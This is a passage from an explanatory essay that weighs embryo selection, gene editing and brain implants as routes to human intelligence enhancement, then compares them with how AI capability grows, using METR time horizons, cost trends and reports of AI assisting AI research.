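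The side effects of selecting for intelligence are harder to know, because many genetic variants affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. In Herasight's sibling data, siblings with higher scores reported better health and more satisfaction with their friendships, and were slightly less neurotic. The researchers found no substantial harmful effects, which fits the earlier observation that intelligence and health tend to go together. Selection also picks only among gene combinations that the parents could have passed on anyway, so a large hidden drawback is less likely than with a new drug. A small increase in the risk of a rare disease could still escape notice, because a disease that affects one person in 200 would appear in only about 50 of every 10,000 volunteers, and UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than average.

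Gusev describes a stranger result from UK Biobank. For cognitive ability, the effects of variants in a child had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects linked to the same variants in the parents. Taken literally, this means that variants that raise a child's score when the child carries them would tend to lower it when only the parents do. Gusev doubts this, and takes the result as a sign that researchers do not understand what their scores measure. Sibling tests keep parental effects from distorting the estimated gain for the selected child, since siblings have the same parents, but they provide less evidence about effects on that child's own children.

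Most parents also want a healthy child, so they will rarely choose by intelligence alone. If they give equal weight to intelligence and one unrelated trait, the expected gain on each falls to 71 percent of what they would get by selecting for that trait alone. For intelligence, the gain falls from 7.2 IQ points to about 5. Gwern argues that selecting on many traits at once is still better because the total benefit is larger.

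Embryo selection has a small effect on a child's later life. In UK Biobank data, the sibling with a polygenic score 1 SD higher had, on average, 0.15 SD more education and 0.10 SD more family income. The best of ten embryos would have a score about 1.1 SDs above the average for the couple's embryos, so the expected difference in income is about 0.1 SD.

### Hundreds of embryos, or several rounds

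The number of eggs limits what selection can do. Hormones can't safely produce many more per cycle, so larger gains would need another source of eggs. Scientists can turn adult skin or blood cells into stem cells, and in mice they have turned stem cells into eggs that produced live pups. Conception, a company backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells, according to City News Service. Making human eggs that are safe enough to become children is still an unsolved problem. An egg has to halve its number of chromosomes correctly and reset the chemical marks that control which genes are active, and mistakes in either can kill the embryo or harm the child.

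If that step worked, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. The best of 500 at an r of 0.44 would gain about 14 points, or nearly 1 SD. IVF losses would matter much less, because even the fourth-best would gain about 11 points. Each embryo would still need a biopsy and DNA test, so at some point another embryo would cost more than it was worth.

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the selection over several generations in a laboratory. The laboratory would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, fertilise the eggs, pick the embryos with the highest scores, and turn cells from those embryos into new eggs and sperm for the next round. Nobody would be born between rounds, so each might take months instead of the roughly 25 years of a human generation. Gwern imagines about a dozen rounds and a cost of $1 million to $100 million. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of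 ten embryos in each round would add less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten.

Gains of that size would reach what the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls strong amplification, which he sets at 7 SDs above the mean. That equals an IQ of 205, but the number has little meaning because no reference sample could exist. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 700 billion would score that high, and fewer than 700 billion people have ever lived.

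A real programme would probably fall short of these estimates. Each round uses up some of the genetic differences that the next round needs. It also reshuffles the chromosomes, which separates variants in the score from the nearby variants that cause the effect, so the score becomes less accurate. Researchers trained the scores on ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of variants still add up several SDs outside the normal range. The laboratory would also have to repeat the cycle from stem cell to embryo many times without building up damage, and nobody has yet shown that even one cycle can be done safely in humans. Parents might also object that the final embryo could have little of either parent's DNA, because the starting cells would probably come from many donors. Crossing it back with the parents' cells would undo much of the gain.

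Another proposal is to select chromosomes before fertilisation. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on one of each, so an embryo receives 46 chromosomes. Suppose each is a coin flip between a better and a worse copy, ignoring the fact that copies swap segments. An average embryo would then get 23 of the better copies and the best of ten would get about 28, but choosing every chromosome separately would secure all 46. That is more than four times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos, or about 30 IQ points at an r of 0.44, close to Gwern's estimate of 2 SDs. However, reading the DNA in an egg or sperm normally destroys the cell.

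### Editing embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the change passes to later generations. It could in principle add variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Editing for intelligence is much harder than editing a single gene, and it requires knowledge that selection does not. Suppose variant A has no effect, but nearly everyone who carries it also carries a neighboring variant, B, which slightly improves memory. A polygenic score may give weight to A instead of B. Selecting an embryo with A still works because B almost always comes with it, but editing A into an embryo that lacks both would achieve nothing. Researchers would therefore need to know which variants cause the difference,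 and they have not identified most of the thousands involved.

They would also need many edits. If each successful edit added 0.2 points (an invented figure), matching the 7-point gain from selecting the best of ten embryos would take 35 edits. If half the targets were variants like A, it would take 70. Every edit adds some risk of changing the wrong place in the genome. An edit made after the embryo has begun to divide may reach only some of its cells, so a biopsy of a few cells could miss the problem.

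Even one edit can badly damage an embryo's DNA. In 2020 a Columbia University team reported using the enzyme Cas9 to cut the DNA of human embryos, trying to repair a mutation that causes blindness. About half the cuts stayed unrepaired, and affected embryos could lose part or all of the chromosome. Newer methods reduce this danger by changing a single DNA letter without cutting through both strands. Columbia researchers were still working on human embryos in 2026. To raise intelligence, researchers would need to learn which edits to make and how to make dozens of them in every cell of an embryo without harming it.

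### Editing adult brains

Editing genes in an adult's brain would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. But every neuron has its own copy of the DNA, so the treatment would have to reach a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The lining of the brain's blood vessels keeps most large molecules out. Some engineered viruses can get through, but the immune system learns to recognise them, so a second dose may fail. The fatty particles that carry some other genetic treatments mostly end up in the liver.

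Even if edits could be delivered to enough neurons in an adult brain, which is still an unsolved problem, they might have little effect. Many of the variants probably act while the brain is developing, and editing a variant that affects how many neurons form before birth wouldn't add neurons in an adult. Others may affect how neurons signal to one another throughout life, and changing those might help. Nobody knows how much of the total effect comes from each kind, because polygenic scores measure the result of carrying a variant from conception.

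### Waiting for children to grow up

Parents who choose an embryo late in 2026 will have a child in 2027 who will turn 25 in 2052. A researcher might finish a doctorate around that age and do their best work some years later. The first children chosen by polygenic score were born around 2020 and will turn 25 in about 2045. Even if clinics could offer iterated selection in 2036, the first people to benefit from it would not turn 25 until about 2062.

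A faster laboratory can't shorten the wait for selected children to grow up. Each child's advantage is also fixed when the embryo is chosen, so a child born in 2027 gains nothing if a company doubles the accuracy of its score in 2030. A second round of ordinary selection would have to wait until the first selected children became parents, and its results would reach adulthood in the late 2070s. How much this matters for research therefore depends partly on what machines can do by the 2050s.

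Few people would be affected at first. Gwern doubts that embryo selection could ever account for more than about 10 percent of births in the United States, because IVF is expensive and unpleasant. If 10 percent of children gained 5 IQ points each, the average for their generation would rise by half a point, a sixth of the 3-point gain from schooling and less lead in the earlier example. The effect would be larger at the top of the range. The share of selected children with an IQ above 130 on the old scale would roughly double, from 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and the number above 130 in the whole generation would rise by about 11 percent.

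## Can a brain implant make a healthy person more capable?

A child chosen by embryo selection needs decades to grow up, but an adult could start using a brain implant within weeks of surgery. According to a Financial Times count from September 2026, relayed by Reporter.gr, fewer than 200 people worldwide have received an implant that turns brain signals into computer commands. Nearly all of them are patients. Implants have given some paralysed people a voice or the use of a computer. It is much less certain that they could add anything for a healthy person, who can already speak and type.

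### Reading signals from the brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode very close to a neuron detects its spikes as small changes in voltage. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded a decade ago, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads. A robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement.

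Software then works out what the spikes mean, which engineers call decoding. During training, the person tries to move a cursor to a target on a screen, so the software can match the spikes to the intended direction. Suppose one electrode picks up 20 spikes a second when the person tries to move left and 5 when they try to move right, while a second electrode picks up the reverse. A later reading of 18 and 6 probably means the person is trying to move left. Real decoders combine hundreds of such signals. Speech decoders use signals from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx to estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

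An implant's recordings change as its electrodes shift and the body's state varies, so decoders lose accuracy over time. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. The company has since trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of their recordings, and some participants now need 10 minutes a week.

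Companies differ in how much surgical risk they accept for a clearer signal. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull weakens the signals too much for reliable commands. Synchron inserts its device through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but mostly limits the user to clicks and simple choices, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив від Neuralink*. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface, while Neuralink inserts threads into the tissue. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to replace electrodes with molecules and ultrasound.

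Investors put more than $1 billion into BCI companies in the first months of 2026, compared with $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined. The Chinese government named BCIs a strategic industry in 2025 and wants two or three world-class companies by 2030. Reporter.gr reports that about a dozen Chinese companies are working on devices that require surgery.

### Sending signals in

Most implants only read signals from the brain. Sending signals into it is harder because current from an electrode makes many nearby neurons fire together, whereas in normal activity neighbouring neurons often carry different signals.

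Stimulation has worked best for simple sensations. Electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch can give a paralysed person some feeling from a robotic hand, which helps them control it. Vision has been more difficult. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work every patient with a retinal implant was still legally blind. A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, had better results in a 2025 trial. After a year, 26 of 32 patients with a common form of age-related sight loss could read noticeably more of an eye chart than before, though what they saw was still blurred and colourless.

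Writing a skill into the brain would be harder still. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would work only if it also matched the second pianist's hands, muscle control, senses and past experience. People build that kind of coordination through practice, as a cyclist learns to balance by making errors, feeling them and correcting them. Stimulation might speed up the practice, but the learner would still need it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could ever write facts or concepts into memory.

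### What patients can do now

The best evidence from daily life comes from a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had also made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and he kept a full-time job. In formal tests, the system decoded more than 99 percent of words correctly. In everyday use, he rated 92 percent of sentences as at least mostly correct.

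Neuralink has reported a faster rate from a much shorter trial. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with errors in 5.8 percent of the output, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The company's engineers also spent 72 hours in the home of a man with ALS, testing a prototype that lets him give tasks to the AI agent Grok by trying to speak.

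Neuralink's most publicised figure is a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second. It appeared in October 2026 with a blog post that The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes. A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a typical test, the person clicks whichever square of a grid lights up. Picking one square out of 900 conveys about 9.8 bits, so on a grid of that size the record would mean about 69 more correct clicks than wrong ones each minute.

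Neuralink says this beats most able-bodied people and puts their normal range with a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found a lower figure for healthy people using a mouse, about 5 to 6 bits per second, but it used a different task and formula. Chip.pl points out that the record comes from Neuralink's own technical publication and that laboratories calculate these scores in different ways. The record is still remarkable for someone who can't use a mouse, but a healthy person who had brain surgery to get the same result would only point and click slightly faster than with a mouse.

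### Is the link too slow?

Musk argues for implants in healthy people on the basis of bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. He says people can't communicate fast enough through their fingers to make full use of AI. "It's just too slow," he said, as quoted by Zheng and Meister. The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes further and expects microscopic robots to connect the human cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Musk also hopes that merging with AI would help people keep up with it, which raises a separate question about who would be in control.

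Zheng and Meister dispute the argument's assumption that people think much faster than they can type or speak. They measure human output by counting only the differences that matter to the task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second.

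The same count puts implants, typing and speech on one scale.

| Way of producing English | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Speech implant used at home for nearly two years | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant's first week | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
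| Narrator at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13.3 |

Slow fingers might limit a typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so recognising one means taking in 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and took slightly longer to make the moves. Studying would have been much quicker than solving if hands were the main bottleneck. Memory champions take in information at similar rates, about 5 bits per second for strings of binary digits and 18 for a shuffled pack of cards.

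Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Their list also includes 39 for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. These estimates are higher partly because they account for less of the predictability of language. Angle puts the limit at under 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He runs Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. But even 50 bits per second would do little to support Musk's argument, because the highest rates on the list are for speaking, reading and recognising objects, which healthy people do without surgery.

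A better reply to Zheng and Meister is that all their measurements come from people using their bodies on tasks with a correct answer. As Jiang notes, the brain could also carry a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody has measured. The bandwidth argument depends on such a stream, and so far the main evidence for it is people's feeling that they have more in mind than they can say.

Recording more neurons would not by itself show whether an implant can make a healthy person more capable. Paradromics reports sending more than 200 bits per second through its device, which it says is 10 to 20 times the rate in Neuralink's trials. Researchers tested the device in sheep by playing tones and decoding the response in the part of the brain that handles hearing. That is a good test of the hardware, but it measures how well the device picks up what the sheep heard, not anything they were trying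 to communicate.

With people, another problem is deciding which signals count as something they want to say. A word can be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, or because they are reading it, considering it or holding it back. Jiang argues that the user has to select and confirm what the implant sends, and that this step will limit the useful rate of communication as devices improve. If an implant could draft 1,000 words a minute from brain activity, a user who reads 250 words a minute would need four minutes to check each minute of output.

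Ordinary computer use still has some room for improvement. An office worker who types 40 words a minute produces about 3 bits per second, and dictation could raise that to 13 without an operation. People also need fewer words when software can use information about their situation. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robot "Siri: sip beer" and leaving the movements to it. Bostrom's objection that people can get most of the benefits of an implant without surgery therefore holds for output as well as input, at least for anyone who can speak.

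### Does each brain have its own code?

Bostrom also objected that brains, unlike computers, have no standard format for storing information. Each brain forms its own patterns of connections as it learns, so the neurons that respond to the idea of a mortgage in one person have no neuron-for-neuron match in another. A device that sent thoughts between brains would have to translate between these patterns. People already use language as a shared code for exchanging thoughts.

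Recent decoders weaken this objection for movement. In one experiment, Neuralink reused a model trained on one participant for another, leaving 99 percent of its internal settings unchanged. The News International reports that the reused model did better than the second participant's existing decoder. Miller, Bouchard and colleagues (*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, 2025) trained a model on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, and it improved decoding on eight tasks. Synchron plans to work with the chipmaker Nvidia to train a model on brain recordings (Fierce Biotech, *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*).

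These results suggest that motor signals have much in common across individuals. That is less surprising than it would be for ideas, since monkeys and humans all have arms to move. Researchers can also check a motor decoder against the movement it was supposed to predict, but they have no equivalent check for a private thought.

### Too few connections

Benson-Tilsen, who favours genetic routes to strong intelligence amplification, thinks today's implants have far too few connections to make anyone much better at solving problems. They have fewer than 10,000, and Benson-Tilsen guesses in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that a major effect would probably need more than a million. According to McGill (2026) in *2026 annual report brain computer*, Neuralink plans to pass 10,000 channels in 2027 and reach 25,000 in 2028, which would still be only a fortieth of a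 million.

Adding electrodes also does damage. Benson-Tilsen says current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and calls the ratio "the butcher number". If each of a million connections killed ten neurons (an invented figure), ten million would die, or about one in every 8,600 neurons in the brain. Although that is a small share, the losses would be concentrated in the small areas that surgeons had chosen for their importance to thinking. Each insertion can also cause bleeding or scarring.

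Electrodes can also move. According to McGill, up to 85 percent of the threads shifted in an early Neuralink patient, although software changes kept the device working. Paradromics announced in October 2026 that electrodes in two sheep had recorded stably for more than four years, and its first human study is under way. An implant in a healthy 30-year-old would have to last several decades to avoid repeat operations.

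### Linking brains to each other

Benson-Tilsen sees a deeper problem with connecting a brain to a computer, which is that nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals to make the person think better. He proposes linking pieces of brain tissue to each other instead, because neurons can already process signals from other neurons and adjust to them.

One version would add connections within a single brain. White matter, the wiring that connects distant regions, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that long-range communication matters for intelligence. Metal wires or optical fibres could carry these signals faster than nerve fibres, but this version would need more than a million connections.

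The other version would link two people. It might work with roughly 10,000 connections, about a hundredth as many as the first version, and implants may soon provide that many. The two people could exchange signals faster than they could speak, perhaps including hunches they could not put into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is worth trying but is not sure it would make them much better at hard philosophical problems.

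Bostrom's point about codes also applies to linking two brains, since each would have to learn to use the other's signals. The two halves of one brain are connected by about 200 million nerve fibres and develop together throughout childhood. Two adults linked by 10,000 electrodes would find it much harder to use each other's signals, though brains do adapt to new inputs and researchers might learn something from the attempt.

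Experiments to date have been much simpler. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University linked the brains of people in groups of three, without surgery, to play a game like Tetris. Two players could see where a falling block had to fit, and each looked at one of two flashing lights to answer whether to rotate it. If the answer was yes, a magnetic pulse to the third player's brain made that player see a flash of light. Five groups made the right choice 81 percent of the time on average. The players could have sent these yes-or-no answers more reliably by speaking.

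### Memory prostheses

The results closest to real enhancement come from memory research in epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains so doctors could find the source of their seizures. A memory prosthesis stimulates the brain while a person is learning to help store what they learn.

Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a brain implant on eight patients in 2018. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, while each patient looked at images to remember. They used the successful attempts to model the firing pattern that accompanied good storage in that patient. Later, they stimulated the hippocampus with the predicted pattern as the patient saw a new image. Short-term memory for the images improved by 37 percent over trials without this stimulation, and longer-term retention improved by 35 percent in a separate test. Because each model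 is based on the patient's own patterns, the method does not require all brains to encode memories in the same way.

Another 2018 trial, by Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues, involved 25 patients learning lists of words. Software stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only when the brain seemed likely to fail to store a word. Recall rose by 15 percent, so a person who normally remembered 4 words from a list would remember about 4.6. But in a 2016 study of 49 patients, memory got worse when researchers stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region without adjusting the timing to the patient's brain activity.

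Patients with epilepsy often have poor memories, so the gains may only make up for a deficit, like many of the gains from stimulants. Healthy people also sometimes fail to store what they see, and Ezzyat's method might help at those moments, but nobody has shown that it does. The tests were short and used pictures or word lists, so they can't show whether a person would learn a language or a profession any faster.

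### What would count as enhancement?

A fair test of a communication implant would compare it with the best tools that don't need surgery. Volunteers would practise extensively with both, then do the same new tasks with the same AI system, sometimes through the implant and sometimes with a keyboard, microphone and screen. Judges would mark the work without knowing which had been used. For a memory prosthesis, researchers could randomly switch the stimulation on and off without telling the volunteers, then test what they remembered a week later. They would also need to check that other abilities had not got worse.

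Few surgeons would operate on healthy volunteers to test a brain implant while the likely benefit is so small, so the first evidence will probably come from patients. If a paralysed programmer or writer with an implant regularly outperformed equally skilled colleagues who had the same software and ordinary tools, healthy people would have some reason to expect a benefit too.

A simpler test of Musk's claim about bandwidth would be for someone to compose original sentences through an implant at, say, 300 words a minute for an hour, then confirm that the words were what they had meant and not a language model's guesses. By Zheng and Meister's count, that would be 25 bits per second, about twice a narrator's rate and more than five times the average in the two-year home trial.

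## Why does machine capability grow and spread differently?

Surgeons have to fit a brain implant into each user's head, but an engineer can put a trained AI system on another computer by copying a file. Most current systems are neural networks, whose abilities depend on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the network's performance. A network with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits in a one-terabyte file. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send that file in about 13 minutes, and the copy has all the original's abilities.

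Nobody can copy a brain the way they can copy a neural network's digital weights. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, calls what the brain does "mortal computation". Because each brain forms its own pattern of connections, whatever a person has not taught or written down dies with them. Digital weights work on any suitable computer, so the knowledge in them can be kept when the hardware fails.

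### Running many copies at once

An owner with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an AI system at the same time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. By mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's working time. Running time does not measure the quality of the work.

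Extra copies help most when answers are easy to check. Suppose a system solves a programming problem half the time, and an automatic test shows whether a solution works. Four independent attempts would produce at least one working solution 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Without a test, the owner would have four answers and no good way to choose among them. But copies share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are never fully independent.

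A long effort can also achieve things that many short ones can't, because each step can build on the last. In 2024 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, gave seven machine-learning research problems to AI agents and 61 human experts. The agents scored higher when everyone had two hours, but the experts made better use of extra time and overtook them when both had eight. Those agents are now far out of date, but repeated short attempts still can't replace cumulative work.

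### Running faster and adding hardware

Bostrom estimates that digital components are ten million times faster than neurons, based on a neuron's peak rate of about 200 spikes per second and a processor running at two billion cycles per second. For communication, he compares the fastest nerve fibres, which carry signals at about 120 metres per second, with light, which travels at 300 million metres per second. Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres across. A computer network linked by optical fibre could be 1,000 kilometres across and meet the same time limit.

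These ratios describe components, but machines' advantage in finished work is much smaller because a network does billions of calculations for every word. Commercial chatbots commonly write 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which is about 2,250 to 4,500 words a minute, or 14 to 28 times the speed of the narrator in the earlier table. Systems that reason before answering lose part of this advantage because they may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees.

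An AI system's owner can add chips to train a larger network, run more copies or let each copy work on a problem for longer. The owner can also quickly reassign the same chips to different work, whereas an immunologist could not learn to design aircraft in a week. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent, and increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the decline.

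### Editing, testing and sharing what one copy learns

Engineers can save a network, change it and return to the saved version if the change makes it worse. They can also give two versions the same 10,000 problems and keep the better one. By contrast, the knapsack trial of stimulants needed four visits from each of 40 adults, and nobody could return a participant to exactly the state they were in before the first capsule.

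Methods for editing a neural network directly are still crude. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers amplified the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They could not have added skill at choosing good experiments in the same way, because nobody knows which patterns produce it. Researchers have a similar problem with editing genes for intelligence, but AI engineers can instead train a model further and see the result in weeks.

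Copies can also share what they learn during training. Suppose 1,000 identical copies each read a different set of documents. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to predict its documents better. The computers average the 1,000 sets of changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one benefits from documents it never read. People have to teach each other through language, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits.

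This kind of sharing mostly stops when training ends, because companies usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. If one copy finds a useful solution for a customer, other copies won't have access to it unless someone gives it to them as text or uses it in later training.

### How fast has capability grown?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of growth in machine capability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The system's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

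*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Growth has since been faster. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on a larger set of tasks, or every 165 days on the old set. More recent estimates are around four months. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes when OpenAI released it in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

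The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each system an ability, choosing the values that best fit all the results, so the index can compare systems that never took the same test. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success has corresponded to about five points. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This agrees with METR's recent estimates but only weakly confirms them, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had measured.

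Prices have changed even more. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the cheapest system that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a multiple-choice exam cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. The cost of educating a child to a given level has never fallen nearly that fast. Users can still spend more overall, because they buy better models and use them more. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up from about $600 in mid-August.

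### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had. For this reason, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. When a system solves nearly every task, there are few failures to show the task length at which its success rate would drop to half.

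In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives two more reasons for caution about the time horizon estimates. METR's task set has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR more often had to guess how long people would take on the very long ones. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra still took the result seriously. In January she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought that prediction was much too low.

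The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal doubling times would understate how much harder the later gains were.

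METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its post on the results, adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the strongest results were on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of tasks with checkable answers by rewarding correct ones, but it is much harder to train a model this way to choose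 a research direction.

### Half the time or four times in five

A system that succeeds half the time can be useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Many jobs need more reliability than that, and the time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at 50 percent but only about an hour at 80 percent. Even 80 percent may be too low for work with many steps. If a project has ten steps and the system gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the whole project without an error about 11 percent of the time. To complete it 82 percent of the time, it would have to get each step right 98 percent of the time.

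Time horizons are much shorter on the everyday work of AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam used company data to estimate that AI systems reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. One cause may be that METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert who knows the code could be up to ten times faster.

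By OpenAI's own estimates, agents have improved quickly from a low starting point. In November, its second *Research acceleration* report estimated how often agents completed researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the type of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

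Naam uses the company data to argue that progress on real work is much slower than the forecasts imply. But his 80 percent horizon is a demanding measure that can miss large gains. An agent that improves from completing 13 percent of long tasks to 35 percent completes almost three times as many, but is still far below 80 percent. Naam is right that a 12-hour time horizon doesn't guarantee 12 hours of unsupervised work.

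### What the brain does with 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI models, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100 hours to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. At full power, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, enough to run 4,900 brains for 25 years. This comparison understates human energy use a little, because people also need bodies, houses and schools.

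People also learn from far less data than language models do. A child may hear or read around 100 million words by early adolescence, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many. Some of the difference reflects what evolution built into the child's brain, and a language model also covers many more subjects and languages. A trained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a conversation, but it normally loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

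Learning from few examples matters most where data are scarce. A surgeon can learn from one unusual operation, and an engineer may have only one failed bridge to study. A system that needs thousands of examples can be useless for such work, even if each copy costs almost nothing.

The supply of chips and electricity limits how many copies of a model can run. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million human brains. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and new factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. A company can therefore copy a model in minutes but may wait years for the hardware to run a million copies. Even so, building a chip factory takes much less time than raising a generation of children.

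### When AI helps to build AI

Good's 1965 argument depends on machines that design better machines. AI companies now use their systems for much of the work of building the next ones, but people still direct it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, though the company used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed at least one human intervention.

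*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate slightly under two. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's published estimate in late September was a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

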